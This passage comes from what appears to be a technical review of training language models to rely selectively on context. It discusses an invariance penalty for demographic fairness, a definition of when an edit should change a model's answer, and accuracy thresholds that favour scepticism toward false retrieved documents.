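Any constant that the reward model adds for a particular prompt now cancels. The penalty is zero when each person's answers would score as well, on average, if they were rewritten for the other person. A zero penalty does not guarantee equal advice, because two different answers can have the same reward.

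### What invariance training achieved

Demir and colleagues started with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had tuned on prompts that mentioned no people. Ordinary GRPO on the invariant pairs raised the reward on separate test prompts but lowered all four of the judges' scores for even treatment. These scores covered the substance of the advice, the ability it assumed, its tone, and unrequested comments about race or gender. The new penalty gave the best overall judge score with a similar test reward. None of the methods kept the model as even-handed as it had been before reinforcement learning.

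An alternative penalty made the model's word probabilities similar under both prompts. It worked well on multiple-choice tests, but longer answers began alike and then diverged. When asked how to reach a savings goal, the model told a white user that race had no bearing on the goal but directed a Black user to Black-led financial institutions.

The three language models used as judges scored each answer without seeing the other, and their agreement was only fair after correcting for chance. Small differences in their scores therefore mean little.

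The researchers also trained on a mixture of prompts and applied the penalty only to the invariant pairs. The model only partly learned when a difference between groups should matter. The judges rated its answers to the dependent pairs about as highly as before training, but on multiple-choice questions that required treating groups differently, it got fewer right than with ordinary GRPO. On a test of yes/no decisions, the gap between groups grew as much as with ordinary GRPO.

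### A definition of selective reliance

Both aims fit one definition, which is that an answer should change when an edit to the input changes what is correct, and otherwise stay the same. If $C(x)$ is the set of correct answers to input $x$, and an edit turns $x$ into $x'$, the new answer should belong to $C(x')$. If $C(x') = C(x)$, the new answer should have the same substance as the original.

The correct answer depends on the request. If a leaflet misprints a dose, the misprint changes the correct answer to "What dose does this leaflet recommend?" but not to "What dose is safe?" Much of the disagreement about reliance comes from treating these two kinds of question as the same. Zahraei and colleagues study the first kind, and Huang and colleagues study the second.

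Suppose an accurate leaflet for an invented drug recommends 40 mg a day, or 20 mg for patients with kidney disease. A doctor gives a model the leaflet and a note saying that Anna's kidneys are healthy, then asks what dose to give her. The answer should change from 40 mg to 20 mg if we edit the note to say that she has kidney disease, but stay at 40 mg if we only change her name to Maria.

Suppose a model gives "40 mg" a probability of 0.9 and "20 mg" a probability of 0.1 for the original note, and reverses them after the note is edited. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two predictions is 1.76 whichever edit caused the reversal. A loss that rewards this divergence therefore gives the same credit for a correct response to kidney disease as for an absurd response to a new name.

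Averaging over many questions does not help if the score still combines both kinds of edit. The table shows how often three imaginary models change their answers.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a change in kidney function | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| After a change of name | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Average sensitivity | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Subtracting the second rate from the first distinguishes these models, but the difference is zero both for a model that always changes its answer and for one that never does. A test therefore needs to report both rates and whether the changed answers are correct.

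Training for one rate can worsen the other. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization (2026)* describes a similar conflict in models' written reasoning. Training models so that their answers respond to mistakes inserted in the reasoning made those answers less stable under paraphrase in 8 of 12 cases.

### How much reliance to train for

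For questions about the world, the right amount of reliance depends on how often the documents are wrong. Suppose that, compared with a model that simply follows its documents, a more sceptical model loses $L$ points of accuracy when they are true and gains $G$ when they are false. The sceptical model is more accurate overall if the share of false documents exceeds

$$f^* = \frac{L}{L+G}$$

Huang and colleagues' results for Llama-3-8B show how much this threshold varies. The table gives accuracy with true and false documents for two methods, placing the document in the prompt and their DPO training. The last column is calculated from those figures.

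| Questions | Accuracy with no document | Document in prompt, true / false | After DPO, true / false | Threshold $f^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit mistakes | 76.7% | 89.8% / 9.7% | 87.5% / 71.6% | 4% |
| TriviaQA | 69.7% | 96.0% / 12.0% | 85.3% / 61.0% | 18% |
| PopQA | 43.0% | 98.3% / 14.3% | 89.3% / 42.7% | 24% |
| Natural Questions | 42.7% | 87.3% / 12.0% | 76.3% / 36.0% | 31% |
| FreshQA (includes recent facts) | 32.7% | 91.3% / 2.7% | 70.0% / 29.3% | 44% |

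When a model already knows many of the answers, a smaller share of false documents is enough to make scepticism the better policy. If repeating a false document and missing a true answer are equally harmful, following the document is better on FreshQA unless nearly half the documents are false. That threshold falls to about 7% if repeating a false document does ten times as much harm as missing a true answer.

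These experiments can't measure how often documents are false in practice, because the researchers chose how many false ones to include. Wu and colleagues give the same warning about their own error rates. A developer would need a sample of real requests and the documents the system retrieved for them. Experts would mark whether each user wanted the document's content or the truth, whether the document was correct and current, and how harmful each kind of error would be.

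The developer could then run a document-following model and a more sceptical one on the same sample, and repeat the test with small edits, some of which should change the answer and some of which should not. The sceptical model is of little use if the system mostly summarizes contracts. If the system answers medical questions from an archive with many outdated guidelines, the sceptical model could be worth using even if it is moderately less accurate on current ones.
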